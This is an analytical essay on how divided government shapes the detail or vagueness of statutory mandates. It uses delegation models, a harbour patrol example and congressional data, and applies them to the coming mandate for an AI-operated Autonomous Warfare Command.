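# Delegation under divided government: detailed statutory limits, vague compromise mandates, and the law of AI-operated forces

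## Mandates, discretion and divided government

Delegation means handing part of a decision to someone else. A legislature delegates when it passes a law that sets a goal and leaves an agent, such as an agency, a minister or a military commander, to work out how to reach it. The agent's mandate is the text, such as a statute, resolution, directive or standing order, that sets out what the agent may and must do. Discretion is the range of actions the mandate leaves the agent free to choose. Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, treat discretion as a continuum, from specific legislation in which Congress leaves the executive nothing to decide to very general laws that leave it nearly everything.

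How specific a mandate is depends partly on who has to agree to it. Its writers often belong to rival parties, and there are good arguments both that rivalry makes the text more detailed and that it makes the text vaguer.

### Why legislatures delegate, and what they risk

The usual reasons for delegating are expertise, time and changing conditions. An agency can employ specialists to run tests and gather data, which 535 members of Congress and their staff cannot do on every subject. Delegating technical detail also leaves lawmakers more time for work that wins votes. And an agency can adjust a number as conditions change, without waiting for lawmakers to amend a statute. Epstein and O'Halloran give airline safety as an example of a subject that lawmakers are glad to delegate, because it is technical, nearly everyone wants fewer accidents, and politicians get little credit when planes land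 safely. Their opposite example is tax law, which Congress writes in great detail because tax breaks for particular industries are politically valuable and lawmakers would find them hard to hand out through an agency.

The risk of delegation is drift, in which an agent moves away from what those who wrote its mandate intended. An agency can drift without breaking any law. Epstein and O'Halloran explain this by asking who could undo the agency's decision, which in the United States normally requires the House, the Senate and the president to act together.

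An agency has more discretion when the people who would have to correct it disagree more. Suppose a policy can run from 0 (lenient) to 10 (strict). The House wants 2, the Senate 4 and the president 8, and they compromise on a law meant to deliver 5. The agency wants 9, so it moves the policy to 8. Both chambers object, but the president prefers 8 and will veto any bill that reverses the change. Ignoring veto overrides, every point between 2 and 8 is safe from repeal, because any change from such a point would make at least one of the three worse off. If the three had wanted 4, 5 and 6, the agency could have gone no further than 6.

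### Limits beforehand and oversight afterwards

Ex ante limits are restrictions that lawmakers write into the mandate before the agent acts. Some set procedures, such as whom the agency must consult, what it must report, and which criteria it must weigh. Others limit the action itself. Epstein and O'Halloran mention a law that lets an agency set farm price supports only between 60 and 90 percent of parity, a benchmark price for farm goods. They also imagine a clause in the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 that limits airborne benzene to one part per million. In the numerical example, a clause confining the policy to between 4 and 6 would stop the agency from going above 6. Courts would enforce the clause, so Congress would not need to find a new majority.

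Tight limits can make agencies less effective. Terry Moe, a political scientist whom Epstein and O'Halloran quote, described control through "excruciating detail" as a way of burdening agencies with structures that make them bad at their jobs.

Oversight, by contrast, takes place while the agent acts or afterwards. Lawmakers hold hearings, cut budgets and reject nominees, and courts review decisions. The political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz distinguished "police patrol" oversight, in which lawmakers look for problems themselves, from "fire alarm" oversight, in which they wait for affected groups to complain, which takes much less effort. The wording of a statute is on the record, but how well either kind of oversight works is hard to observe, because an agency that is never punished may be out of control or may be staying in line for fear of punishment.

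Legislatures can also use oversight in place of detailed statutes. Huber, Shipan and Pfahler (2001), in *Legislatures and Statutory Control of Bureaucracy*, argue that a legislature with an easy way to veto an agency's rules has less reason to write long instructions. Oversight is a weaker substitute when the agency is an armed force, because a hearing can change future orders but cannot undo a shot already fired.

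### Two forms of divided government

Divided government occurs when the chief executive's party does not control every chamber of the legislature. Huber and colleagues distinguish two forms. In a united opposition legislature, one party holds both chambers and another holds the executive. In a split legislature, different parties hold the two chambers.

Democrats won both the House and the Senate in the November 2026 midterm elections (NPR, *Democrats win full control of Congress*, 2026), so the Republican president, Donald Trump, will face a legislature controlled by the opposition from January 2027. Mesa's *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (2026) put the outcome at 54 or more Democratic senators and about 255 representatives. That is short of the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone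 votes. Trump therefore remains a veto player, an actor whose consent the others need to adopt or change a mandate. Before the election he said, "I'll become Mr. Veto," and then predicted that the two sides would probably make deals at some point. They will have to agree on some bills, since Congress must pass twelve appropriations bills a year to fund the government.

The form of division will matter because it affects how hard it is for the actors whose consent is necessary to agree on a text. A united opposition legislature needs only the executive's agreement, so it can choose the version it likes best from those the executive would rather sign than have no bill. In a split legislature, the executive's allies control a chamber that must pass the bill. They have little reason to restrict agencies that already do what they want, and they can fight a limit during drafting, before the bill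 reaches the executive.

### Four kinds of text

Arguments about delegation often confuse how much a mandate allows with how clear it is. To separate the two, suppose a legislature sets up a patrol force to guard a harbour. One night a boat without lights enters at speed and does not answer the radio. Nobody aboard has fired. May the patrol fire at it?

| Kind of text | Wording of the mandate | May the patrol fire at the boat? |
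|---|---|---|
| Detailed limit | "The patrol may fire only at a vessel that has fired first." | No |
| Broad but clear grant | "The patrol may fire at any vessel that enters the harbour at night." | Yes, if the commander chooses |
| Vague limit | "The patrol may fire only when necessary against a serious threat." | It depends on what "serious threat" means, and on who decides |
| Silence | "The patrol shall guard the harbour," with no clause on firing | It depends on other laws and orders |

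An outsider with the text and the patrol's logbook could tell whether the commander had complied with the detailed limit or the broad grant, even though the two allow very different things. Compliance with the vague limit is harder to judge. A patrol that sank a rowing boat at noon for sport would breach it on any reading, but the limit does not settle less extreme cases, such as the unlit boat.

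When a legislature is silent rather than vague, the agent has no phrase to interpret and relies on whatever powers it has from elsewhere. For example, in September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command for the military's drone operations, as Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. A new unified combatant command, a headquarters with forces from several services, requires authorization by statute. The officials in charge of the project plan to confer with Congress by the end of December on the powers they want for it, according to a memo that Vincent (2026) describes in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. If Congress passes nothing, they wrote, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary." The project would then have a substantial share of the powers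 the secretary already holds, though less power than its leaders want.

Statutory text can be vague for several reasons. In *Chevron U. S. A. v. Natural Res. Def. Council* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide what "stationary source" meant in the Clean Air Act. The Environmental Protection Agency had allowed states to treat a whole plant as one source, as if it were under a single bubble. A firm could then add a polluting unit without the strictest review if the plant's total emissions did not rise significantly. Opponents wanted each large unit to count separately.

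The justices found no answer in the statute and offered three possible reasons. Congress may have wanted the agency's experts to strike the balance. It may never have considered the question at that level of detail. Or perhaps neither side could win a majority, and each took its chances with the agency's decision.

The justices added that it did not matter to a court which guess was right, but it matters a great deal for predicting how much discretion a mandate will contain, because only the failure to find a majority comes from disagreement among legislators. That failure is also a natural setting for compromise wording, which negotiators choose because parties who disagree on substance can all accept it.

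### Who has the last word on a vague limit

Suppose the harbour patrol has the vague mandate, and its commander concludes that an unlit boat is a serious threat. If an admiral ashore has already ruled that only a vessel showing a weapon counts as one, the commander may not fire. The vague mandate then limits the commander nearly as tightly as the detailed one would. The discretion now lies with the admiral, who could have ruled the other way, or with the judges if a court can review the ruling.

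A vague limit therefore widens the agent's discretion only if nobody with authority overrules the agent's interpretation of it. There may be no one with that authority, or the person who has it may learn of the interpretation too late or agree with it.

Until 2024, the *Chevron* decision required courts to accept an ordinary American agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, so the agency could usually fill gaps in the text. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. As the Congressional Research Service explains in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024), courts must now use their own judgment to decide what a statute means, although they may still consult the agency's view.

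The justices accepted that a vague term such as "appropriate" or "reasonable" can still grant an agency flexibility. When it does, a court sets the outer limits of that grant and checks that the agency reasoned its way to a decision within them. But judges may instead read the same word as a limit that they must define, and the agency may not know which reading applies until someone sues.

Much of this does not apply on the battlefield. The power of review at issue in *Loper Bright* comes from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, and Congress excluded certain bodies from that act's definition of an agency. The exclusions, listed in the U.S. Code's *Application; definitions* (2011), include "military authority exercised in the field in time of war" and military authority in occupied territory. They do not cover everything armed forces do. *A History of the Military Authority Exception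 in the Administrative Procedure Act* calls the act an essential route to court for people who challenge military decisions, particularly over civil liberties or environmental law.

During a wartime patrol, though, the people who can overrule the commander in time are mostly the commander's superiors, up to the president. This is awkward for an opposition legislature because it distrusts the president, the official best placed to correct a loose reading.

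### Two rival predictions

The distrust prediction is that divided government reduces the agent's discretion, because lawmakers who distrust the executive write tighter limits in advance. The consent prediction is that it increases the agent's discretion, because negotiators who need one another's agreement settle on looser wording.

The distrust prediction rests on the ally principle, the idea that a principal (whoever delegates) gives more discretion to an agent whose preferences are closer to its own. Epstein and O'Halloran use party as a proxy for preferences, reasoning that presidents can steer agencies through appointments. They therefore expect Congress to delegate less to a president of the other party. The consent prediction starts from that president's power to refuse to sign a bill. Huber and colleagues recognize the difficulty that the executive most wants to avoid detailed legislation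 exactly when the legislature most wants to write it.

Both predictions can be true of the same statute. A mandate for the harbour patrol might specify the zone, the hours and the reporting deadlines but leave "serious threat" undefined because the parties could not agree on that clause. A count of its restrictions would suggest a tight mandate, even though the commander would have wide discretion to decide whether the unlit boat was a serious threat.

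The same texts could govern an AI-operated force, a military organization in which AI systems, rather than people, do much of the command or combat work. In the harbour, software would classify the boat as a serious threat or not, and might also give the order to fire.

The Autonomous Warfare Command is similar to such a force. It will have a four-star headquarters, and its mission in the memo is mainly to build and sustain low-cost unmanned equipment, with no mention of handing command to software. Its mandate will still be an early test of how divided government affects the rules for machines in war. Project leaders want the command to reach initial operational capability by October 1, 2027, about nine months into a Congress that the president's opponents control and whose bills he can veto.

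## How distrust of the executive leads to tighter limits

The prediction that distrust leads to tighter limits comes from a simple economic model in which a principal hands a decision to an agent who knows more but wants something different. Bengt Holmström worked out the standard version in the 1970s, and political scientists later applied it to legislatures and agencies. A legislature can benefit from an agency's knowledge only by leaving it some discretion, and the agency will use some of that discretion to move policy toward its own goals.

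### A worked example

In the harbour patrol example, the commander closes a zone around the harbour mouth to all traffic each night. An attacker can get close if the zone is too narrow, and fishing boats cannot get home if it is too wide. The best width depends on the night's fog, traffic and intelligence reports, none of which the legislature knows when it writes the law.

The legislature first sets bounds on the width. The commander then learns the facts of the night and chooses a width within those bounds.

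Let w be the zone width, in kilometres, that the legislature would choose if it knew the facts. When it writes the law, it knows only that w lies between 0 and R, with every value equally likely. The commander wants a width of w + b, where the bias b is a fixed positive amount. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the width it gets and the width it wants, so an error of 200 metres counts four times as much as one of 100 metres.

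Suppose R = 1 and b = 0.3. With no limit, the commander overshoots by 0.3 every night, and the legislature loses 0.3² = 0.090. If the legislature instead fixes the width by statute, the best choice is 0.5, the middle of the range, which gives an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. The legislature therefore does slightly better with a fixed width that ignores the weather than with no limit on a fully informed commander.

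A cap is better than either. Let the law allow any width up to c. On nights when the commander wants less than c, the cap changes nothing and the legislature loses b². On all other nights the commander chooses c, and the legislature loses (c − w)². Averaging over all values of w gives the expected loss:

L(c) = [b²(c − b) + ((R − c)³ + b³) / 3] / R

The slope of this curve is [b² − (R − c)²] / R. It is zero when R − c = b, so the best cap is

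c = R − b

and the expected loss under it is b² − 4b³/(3R). With R = 1 the figures are as follows.

| Bias b | Best cap | Expected loss with that cap | With no cap | With a fixed width of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0087 | 0.010 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

A general rule in *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) explains the result. The best cap is the choice the principal would make knowing only that the cap binds. With b = 0.3, the cap of 0.7 binds whenever w is above 0.4, and the average of w between 0.4 and 1 is 0.7.

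At b = 0.5 the commander always wants a zone at least 0.5 wide, and the law allows no more than that, so the zone is 0.5 every night. The law would still appear to grant discretion ("any width up to 0.5"), but a rule fixing the width at 0.5 would have the same effect.

The legislature does not need to set a minimum width, because this commander never wants too narrow a zone. It also would not gain from banning widths in the middle of the range, such as those between 0.45 and 0.55. That ban would push the commander to a wider zone about as often as to a narrower one, so the average overshoot would stay at 0.3 and the zone would fit the night's conditions less well. Holmström proved that, under these assumptions, no other set of permitted choices is better than a single unbroken range. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek 2008) extended the result to more general settings, provided that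 the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's.

### Conflict narrows discretion and uncertainty widens it

Under the best cap, the commander's choices run from b to R − b, a range of R − 2b. With R = 1, raising the bias from 0.1 to 0.3 halves the range from 0.8 to 0.4. The legislature's expected loss also rises, so if it could choose its commander, it would pick one who agreed with it. Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, call this preference for like-minded agents the "ally principle". In Holmström's example, like-minded agents also get more discretion.

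Uncertainty has the opposite effect. If the bias stays at 0.5, where delegation was worth nothing, but w ranges from 0 to 2, the best cap is 1.5. With that cap, the legislature's expected loss is 0.167, compared with 0.333 under the best fixed width. The legislature accepts the same bias because its ignorance would now do more harm. A legislature may therefore distrust an executive deeply and still leave it wide discretion on a subject that few legislators understand. In this example, each increase of 0.1 in bias cancels out an increase of 0.2 in R.

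These results depend little on squaring the losses. If losses grew in proportion to the error, the best cap would still be R − b. Bendor and Meirowitz (2004), in *Spatial Models of Delegation*, likewise found that surprisingly few results in the field depend on the principal's dislike of risk.

Anesi and Seidmann make a more important change by replacing the continuous range of conditions with a short list of equally likely ones. A small increase in bias then usually raises every permitted choice without changing how many there are. The legislature drops the highest choice only when the bias passes certain critical levels. If real mandates work this way, a modest increase in distrust may change the numbers in the text without leaving the agent fewer choices.

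The principal in their model also has a reason to ban compromises. They compare such a ban to a judge's instruction that jurors not convict on a lesser charge merely because they are unsure about the more serious one.

Ball and Gao drop the assumption that the agent learns the facts without effort. An agent with little choice has little reason to make that effort. The principal may therefore ban the choice that an uninformed agent would make, so that staying uninformed is worse for the agent. If the two agree completely, the ban also removes the principal's own best guess, so it hurts the principal less when the agent is slightly biased. Depending on how hard the facts are to learn, the principal can therefore do better with a slightly biased agent than with an unbiased one. This exception applies to small biases and does not give a legislature a reason to trust an executive with very different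 aims.

Gersen and Vermeule (2012) go further in *Delegating to Enemies*, arguing that the ally principle fails in many historical cases. They also describe it as an axiom of all public law theories of delegation, which is a good reason to test it on actual statutes.

### Make or buy

So far the legislature's only alternative to delegation has been a crude fixed rule. Real legislatures can also work out the details themselves, and Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *Delegating Powers*, built their theory around the choice between doing that and delegating. They compare Congress to a manufacturer that can make a part in its own factory or buy it from a supplier. Economists explain the manufacturer's decision by transaction costs, the costs of arranging and policing each option, and Epstein and O'Halloran call their approach "transaction cost politics."

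Congress can make policy itself, by settling the details in committee and passing them on the floor, or it can delegate to the executive and accept some drift from what it wants. Making policy itself is difficult because information is hard to get, two chambers have to agree, and members trade votes for each other's projects, which raises the cost of even simple bills. Epstein and O'Halloran expect legislators to choose the mix of the two that best serves their own re-election, which may not be the mix that produces the best policy.

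Congress set tariff rates in great detail in the Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act of 1930. Epstein and O'Halloran cite the act as perhaps the most spectacular case of unrestrained vote trading. They quote Farber and Frickey, who wrote that the job of developing the numbers fell largely to the industries that stood to gain. Four years later, Congress let the president cut tariffs by up to 50 percent without returning for approval, a limit that anyone could check.

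Their account also explains why later oversight is a poor substitute for limits in the statute. Congress delegates the subjects it handles worst, and legislators who lacked the time, knowledge or will to decide a question themselves will still lack them when they have to supervise someone else's decision.

A legislature that distrusts the executive can also delegate to someone else. After the Vietnam War, the Defense Department closed nearly five hundred military bases, and many members of Congress believed that it had singled out Democratic districts. In 1976 Congress required a full environmental impact statement before any further closure, which stopped closures for twelve years. By the late 1980s, closing bases was expected to save $2 billion to $5 billion a year. But members did not want to vote on a list of each other's bases, and the Democratic majority did not want a Republican administration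 to choose the bases.

In 1988 Congress gave the job of choosing which military bases to close to a commission of twelve. No more than half of its staff could be people who had worked for the Defense Department, and each closure had to pay for itself within six years. The defense secretary had to accept or reject the whole list. If he accepted it, the list took effect unless both chambers passed a resolution of disapproval, which the president could veto. The commission recommended closing 86 bases, and the House overwhelmingly defeated an attempt to block the list. Democrats suspected that the executive would target their districts if it chose the bases itself, and the suspicion was reasonable. Two years later, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney proposed closures in which more than 99 percent of the lost jobs would have been in Democratic districts.

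In the model's terms, Congress had found an agent with a smaller b. Distrust of a president may therefore affect who receives a power as well as how tightly the statute limits it. Giving the power to someone else is harder when armed forces are in action, because a commission can choose which bases to close but cannot command a patrol.

### From distrust to divided government

The model contains no parties or elections. Epstein and O'Halloran add them through the president's power of appointment, which makes an agency's b larger when the president and the congressional majority belong to different parties. An election can therefore raise b overnight without any change in the subject. Divided government should then lead to tighter mandates, a prediction Epstein and O'Halloran later tested on important American laws since the Second World War.

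*Delegation and Lobbying* (Groll and O'Halloran 2025) models a Congress that chooses a baseline policy and how far the agency may move from it in either direction. When Congress cares only about policy and nobody lobbies, the best limit is the size of the largest possible shock minus the gap between Congress and the agency. This limit is the harbour cap in different notation, since it allows the same range of choices.

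However, statutes usually outlast presidents. Suppose a president of the legislature's own party would appoint a commander with a bias of 0.1, and an opposing president one with a bias of 0.3. A legislature facing the opposing president writes a cap of 0.7. If its own party later wins the presidency and the cap stays, the legislature's expected loss is 0.015, compared with 0.010 without a cap. A limit that suits a distrusted executive can therefore be worse than no limit under a trusted one. This gives legislators who expect their party to win the next presidential election a reason to write a looser limit or give it an expiry date.

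If both kinds of president are equally likely and one cap has to serve for both, the best cap is about 0.78. This is slightly tighter than the 0.8 that legislators would choose if they split the difference and treated the bias as a known 0.2, because squared losses give the worse commander more weight. Laussel and Long (2019) reach the same conclusion in a model where voters write a constitution for a future politician. Uncertainty about the world widens the permitted range, while uncertainty about the politician's preferences narrows it. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* (Tanner 2018) shows that a sufficiently risk-averse principal does best by setting the same cap for everyone, rather than offering a choice of terms and seeing which one the commander picks.

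### How well the assumptions hold

The legislature must keep to the limits it has set, even when it would later prefer to change them. If the commander chooses a zone of 0.5 and the bias is known to be 0.3, the legislature can work out that w was 0.2 and would then like to shrink the zone. A commander who expected that would stop making choices that reveal w. When w is 0.9, both sides want a zone wider than the cap of 0.7, but if the legislature granted exceptions on request, the commander would request one every night.

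The American Congress probably meets this condition quite well because it is slow. The obstacles that keep it from correcting a drifting agency also make it hard to revise the cap. Even a principal that cannot bind itself may behave as if it could when it faces the same kind of decision repeatedly. In *Relational Delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek study such a principal facing a series of agents. When the agents' bias is small, letting them decide up to a threshold is almost always best.

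Someone also has to enforce the bounds. Epstein and O'Halloran rely on the courts, because they think a court would lose credibility by disregarding an explicit mandate. A numerical cap makes enforcement easier, since a judge can check the zone's width against the cap without deciding how wide the zone should have been. If nobody enforces the cap, the legislature again loses 0.090 a night. Switching to a fixed width would not help, because that needs enforcing too, so the legislature can only choose whether to have a patrol at all.

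Enforcement is most doubtful in emergencies. *Regulatory Pluralism Empirical Analysis* (2023) reports Adrian Vermeule's view that courts' use of procedures to limit agencies is largely a fiction in national emergencies. It also describes a common explanation for why agencies skip procedures that statutes require, which is that the president chooses not to enforce them and courts defer to that choice. Both points concern procedures, which are easier to set aside quietly than a numerical limit. But the main statutory route to court is closed for a force in the field in wartime, so the assumption that limits will be enforced is weakest there.

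Applying the model to divided government also requires assuming that the agency sides with the president. Epstein and O'Halloran acknowledge that officials may care more about their budgets, professional reputations or next jobs, but they concentrate on political control because it is the motive most sensitive to outside political conditions. If career officials with settled views chose the width of the zone, b would be the same before and after an election, and divided government would have no effect. An armed force fits the assumption better than most agencies do, because its chain of command ends with the president.

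Outside pressure can also lead an agency to act against its own preferences. In Groll and O'Halloran's model, an industry lobbies the agency to soften its rules. Congress then prefers an agency somewhat stricter than itself, because the lobbying moves the final rule back to where Congress wanted it. This means the ally principle fails in its simple form. Greater uncertainty still leads Congress to grant more discretion. When Congress cares only about policy, it still grants less discretion as the gap grows between what it wants and what the agency will do under pressure.

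The model's least realistic assumption for the United States is that the legislature writes the cap alone, as a single actor with a single view of the agency. This describes a united opposition legislature fairly well, at least until the bill reaches the president, who can veto it. In a split legislature, one chamber may see a bias of 0.3 where the other sees almost none, and the formula does not determine which chamber's cap to adopt.

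Even a united legislature normally needs the president's signature. Suppose the president wants the same zones as the commander. With b = 0.3, a cap of 0.7 gives the president an expected loss of 0.072, while a law with no cap gives a loss of zero. The president would therefore veto the cap unless having no law would be worse than having the cap.

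## Evidence from the US Congress

If distrust of the executive leads Congress to write tighter limits, the laws it passes under a president of the other party should leave the executive less to decide. Epstein and O'Halloran tested this on 257 major laws from 1947 to 1992 and found that such laws did leave the executive less discretion on average. The difference is fairly small, and some of it may reflect a change over time that had little to do with party.

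Most of Epstein and O'Halloran's sample comes from a list that the political scientist David Mayhew compiled to find out whether Congress passes fewer important laws under divided government. Mayhew included laws that stood out in the year-end roundups of the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, and added laws that historians and other observers later judged important. Epstein and O'Halloran removed treaties, constitutional amendments and laws without an adequate summary, and added the important laws of 1991 and 1992.

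### How the index works

Epstein and O'Halloran used summaries in the *Congressional Quarterly*, which break each law into its major provisions. The average law had 45 provisions, and between 11 and 12 of them gave the executive some discretion. The delegation ratio, r, is the share of a law's major provisions that give the executive discretion. Epstein and O'Halloran then checked each law for fourteen kinds of constraint on how the executive could use that discretion.

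| Kind of constraint | What it means | Share of laws with it |
|---|---|---|
| Rulemaking requirements | The agency must follow procedures beyond those in the Administrative Procedure Act | 79% |
| Reporting requirements | The agency must report on its rulemaking | 55% |
| Time limits | The authority expires after a fixed period | 50% |
| Spending limits | The law caps what the agency can spend on an activity | 50% |
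| Exemptions | Some group is exempt from part of the law for a time | 46% |
| Appointment limits | The law restricts appointments beyond requiring Senate consent | 32% |
| Consultation requirements | The agency must consult someone before it acts | 29% |
| Appeals procedures | People whom a decision harms can appeal | 26% |
| Compensations | Some group gets extra time or another concession | 16% |
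| Legislative veto | Congress can cancel an agency's rule on its own | 13% |
| Legislative action | A decision takes effect only if Congress approves it | 12% |
| Public hearings | The agency must hold them | 12% |
| Executive action | The president or another agency must approve a decision | 11% |
| Direct oversight | An outside body reviews the agency's work | 7% |

If a law contains k of the fourteen kinds, its constraint score is

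c = r × k/14

and its discretion index is

d = r − c = r × (1 − k/14)

Suppose a harbour patrol act has 20 major provisions, and 10 of them leave the patrol something to decide, so r = 0.5. The act also contains seven of the fourteen kinds of constraint, such as an expiry date, a spending cap and a duty to report. Then c = 0.5 × 7/14 = 0.25, and d = 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. An act that delegated in a quarter of its major provisions and had no constraints would get the same score.

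The index counts kinds of constraint regardless of how strict they are, so a duty to report lowers the score as much as a rule that nothing takes effect until Congress approves it. It also counts all major provisions equally. Suppose legislators add a twenty-first provision to the harbour act, forbidding the patrol to fire at any vessel that has not fired first. This would be the most important limit in the act, but it would lower the delegation ratio only from 10/20 to 10/21, and d only from 0.25 to about 0.24.

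The larger problem for comparing the distrust and consent predictions is that the index does not separate broad grants from vague limits. A provision that lets the patrol fire at any vessel entering at night counts as one delegation, and so does one that lets it fire "only when necessary against a serious threat." If rival parties agreed on vaguer wording in a provision that would have delegated anyway, d would stay the same. The index is therefore better at detecting the tighter limits in the distrust prediction than the looser wording in the consent prediction.

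### A small difference under divided government

The average law scored 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only nine laws scored above 0.5, and 25 scored zero, most of them on taxes, Social Security or the minimum wage. On average, 28 percent of a law's provisions delegated authority, and the constraints offset roughly a third of that delegation.

Epstein and O'Halloran then used regressions to separate the effect of divided government from the effects of the subject's complexity and of how far the committee that reported the bill differed from its party as a whole. They measured complexity in three ways, including the number of hearings the committee usually held.

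Divided government lowered d by 0.04, whichever measure of complexity the regressions used. The t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) was between −2.9 and −3.1. Researchers usually treat anything beyond 2 in either direction as unlikely to be chance. A second set of regressions replaced the yes-or-no measure of divided government with the share of seats held by the president's opponents, and the coefficient was −0.17 or −0.18. This means d was 0.05 to 0.06 lower at the highest seat share in the data than at the lowest.

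A drop of 0.04 is about a fifth of the average score and a quarter of the standard deviation (0.16). For an average law, it is equivalent to adding two more of the fourteen kinds of constraint or removing the executive's discretion from two or three of the 45 provisions. An official would notice the change, but the law would still delegate authority.

The other two influences were about as strong. Congress delegated more on complex subjects, as the theory predicts when a legislature knows less than its agent. It also delegated more when the committee was unrepresentative, which gave Congress reason to distrust the committee's work.

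The −0.04 deserves less confidence than its t-statistic suggests, because all the laws of one Congress share the same value for divided government. The regressions have 292 observations, since a law that went to several committees could count more than once, but these come from only 23 Congresses. The robust standard errors that Epstein and O'Halloran used do not by themselves correct for this.

A more serious problem is that divided government became more common over time, from four of the 11 Congresses that met between 1947 and 1968 to ten of the 12 that met between 1969 and 1992. Discretion also fell over the whole period, and the regressions do not control for the passage of time. Some of the apparent effect of party could therefore be a general trend.

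The Congresses that fit the party explanation worst are consistent with this suspicion. Epstein and O'Halloran list three that granted notably more discretion than the balance of seats would predict, all of which met before 1971. The four that granted notably less all met after 1976, and they include both Congresses under President Carter, whose party controlled the House and the Senate.

The downward trend came from the constraints, which increased after the war while the share of provisions that delegated stayed roughly level. Epstein and O'Halloran give a reason unrelated to party: as government grew, a fixed number of legislators found it harder to watch everything, so they enlisted courts, interest groups and other officials to help. But distrust may also have caused part of the increase, since Democratic Congresses faced Republican presidents for much of the 1970s and 1980s. These regressions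 cannot show how much each contributed.

They also cannot show whether a split legislature behaves differently from a united opposition one. The yes-or-no measure combines the two, and the seat-share measure averages the two chambers. Different parties held the House and the Senate in only three of the fourteen divided Congresses in the data, from 1981 to 1986. The finding is therefore mostly about united opposition legislatures, like the one that will meet in January 2027.

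### Why defence laws score high

Laws on defence and foreign policy are among those that leave the executive the most discretion. When Epstein and O'Halloran plotted average discretion by committee, Armed Services was at or near the top, at roughly 0.3. Its laws also granted more discretion than the committee's number of hearings would predict.

Two laws in the sample scored the maximum of 1.00: a 1961 appropriation for an Inter-American program and the Selective Service Amendments Act of 1969, which let President Nixon change how the draft selected men. A law scores 1.00 if every major provision delegates authority and the law contains none of the fourteen kinds of constraint. A short law can reach that score by delegating a single decision, so the score is a poor guide to how much power a law delegates.

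Democrats controlled both chambers in 1969, so Congress gave Nixon this broad discretion under divided government. Five of the twelve laws with the most discretion (about 42 percent) date from periods of divided government, compared with about 61 percent of all observations in the data. One of the five is the 1958 act that created NASA. High-discretion laws were thus somewhat rarer under divided government, but they were not unusual.

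Epstein and O'Halloran explain that defence resembles airline safety, because failures are drastic and successes win few votes. Uncertainty probably matters too, because Congress cannot know in advance what a force will meet, and in the harbour model uncertainty widens the best range. Members of Congress have guarded their control much more closely where defence spending reaches particular districts, as with military bases.

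Part of the pattern may come from the index itself. Epstein and O'Halloran drew their fourteen kinds of constraint from studies of congressional oversight and from the laws in their sample, most of which concern civilian matters. Several of these constraints, such as public hearings and appeals, make little sense for a force in action. A patrol can't hold a hearing before it fires, and an appeal comes too late to save a boat that has been sunk. Military laws will therefore tend to contain fewer of these constraints and score higher on discretion, even when legislators want tight control.

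Armed Services laws leave about 0.12 more discretion than the average law, or three times the estimated effect of divided government. If that effect were the same across subjects, a typical defence law written under divided government would still leave more discretion than an average law written under unified government. But the regressions estimate a single effect for all subjects. Distrust might matter more in defence, where the president commands the agent directly, or less, because legislators are reluctant to restrict troops.

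### Disagreement over what counts as delegation

Researchers have tested these theories less often than one might expect. Bolton and Thrower, who have also worked on measuring discretion, attribute this largely to how hard discretion is to measure. Researchers reach different answers even on the simplest question, whether a law delegates at all.

Epstein and O'Halloran found no executive delegation in 25 of their 257 laws, or nearly 10 percent. *How many major US laws delegate to federal agencies?* found delegation in more than 99 percent of significant laws from 1947 to 2016. The two sets of laws overlap heavily, so most of the disagreement must come from the method. The later study searched the text of the laws and used a database of agencies' regulatory activity, whereas Epstein and O'Halloran counted delegation only where the *Congressional Quarterly*'s summary included a major provision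 giving the executive discretion.

The Internal Revenue Code of 1954 shows how much a law's delegation score can depend on the summary used to code it. The code had 71 major provisions, and Epstein and O'Halloran scored its delegation at zero. It is hard to believe that the Treasury had nothing to decide under an entire tax code. More likely, whatever Congress left to the Treasury was too minor or routine to appear in the summary as a delegation.

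The index can still be useful for comparing laws. If the summaries missed minor delegations equally often under unified and divided government, the scores would all be too low, but the difference between them could still be about right. The comparison would be biased if the journalists who wrote the summaries paid more attention to limits on the president when the parties were fighting over those limits. The constraint count would then rise under divided government even if the laws had not changed.

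A count of provisions also leaves out who holds power over whom. Shaffer (2021) starts from the idea that laws establish relationships between actors, describing who can do what, when and to whom. In the harbour example, a law that requires the commander to get an admiral's permission before firing differs greatly from one that requires the commander to tell the admiral afterwards, but Epstein and O'Halloran's index would score the two alike.

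Mayhew's list leaves out everyday legislation too. Party leaders probably bargain hardest over major laws, so divided government may well affect routine bills less. The regressions also have no measure of how closely the public followed an issue, which may affect how much legislators want to decide for themselves.

Newer databases may make it easier to cover more laws. *Introduction to the Nondelegation Project (Beta), Version 1.0* (McLaughlin and Scacchi 2025) describes a database that links agencies' rules to the statutes that authorized them and uses AI to sort those statutes by type of delegation. Its publisher, the Pacific Legal Foundation, is an advocacy group that campaigns against broad delegation, so the category definitions deserve scrutiny. The database also starts from rules agencies have issued. To test the distrust prediction, researchers would need to match each statute with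 the party control of the Congress that passed it.

### More detailed laws and more private lawsuits

In *Legislative Capacity & Administrative Power Under Divided Polarization*, Farhang (2021) uses the content of laws to dispute many scholars' argument that divided government and polarized parties free agencies from control because a deadlocked Congress cannot pass laws to correct them. The data cover 217 significant laws from 1947 to 2008 that regulate civil conduct, in fields such as labor, banking and the environment. Coders counted each separate command in a law and the words Congress used to specify it.

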